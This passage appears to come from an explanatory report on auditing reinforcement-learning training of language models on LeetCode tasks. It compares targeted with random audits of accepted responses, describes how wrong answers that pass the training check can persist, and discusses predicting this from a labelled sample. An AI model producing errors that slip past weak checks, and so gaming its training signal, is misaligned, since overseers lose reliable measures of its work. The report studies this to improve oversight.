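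Conversely, targeted audits give a misleading error rate. In the first five steps on LeetCode, 55 to 63 percent of audited responses were errors under targeted auditing, compared with 44 to 46 percent under random auditing. Weighting each response by the inverse of its chance of being audited couldn't correct the difference, because most groups with many accepted responses had no chance of an audit. The targeted design can also fail without this being obvious from the training labels. When it could audit only 10 percent of accepted responses on LeetCode, it left errors in 40 to 45 percent of all responses.

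A labelled sample did help to predict such failures. For each of 39 runs, Li and colleagues applied the strong check to the policy's responses to about 1,000 prompts, either before the run or afterwards from the same starting point. They calculated whether the planned design would, on balance, reinforce or discourage the accepted errors. This correctly predicted whether errors would persist or nearly disappear in 33 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance. Unlike a plain error rate, the calculation weights each error by its effect on training. It was less useful for choosing between designs, because one that scored better than the targeted design did worse in training. The researchers have not compared it with a simpler way of predicting the outcome.

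A developer can keep the two purposes separate by dividing the labels between them. Of 1,000 labels for accepted responses from one checkpoint, 800 could go to targeted audits that correct training and 200 to a simple random sample that measures the error rate. If 20 percent of accepted responses were bad, the random sample would estimate that share to within about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a failure as large as the one on LeetCode.
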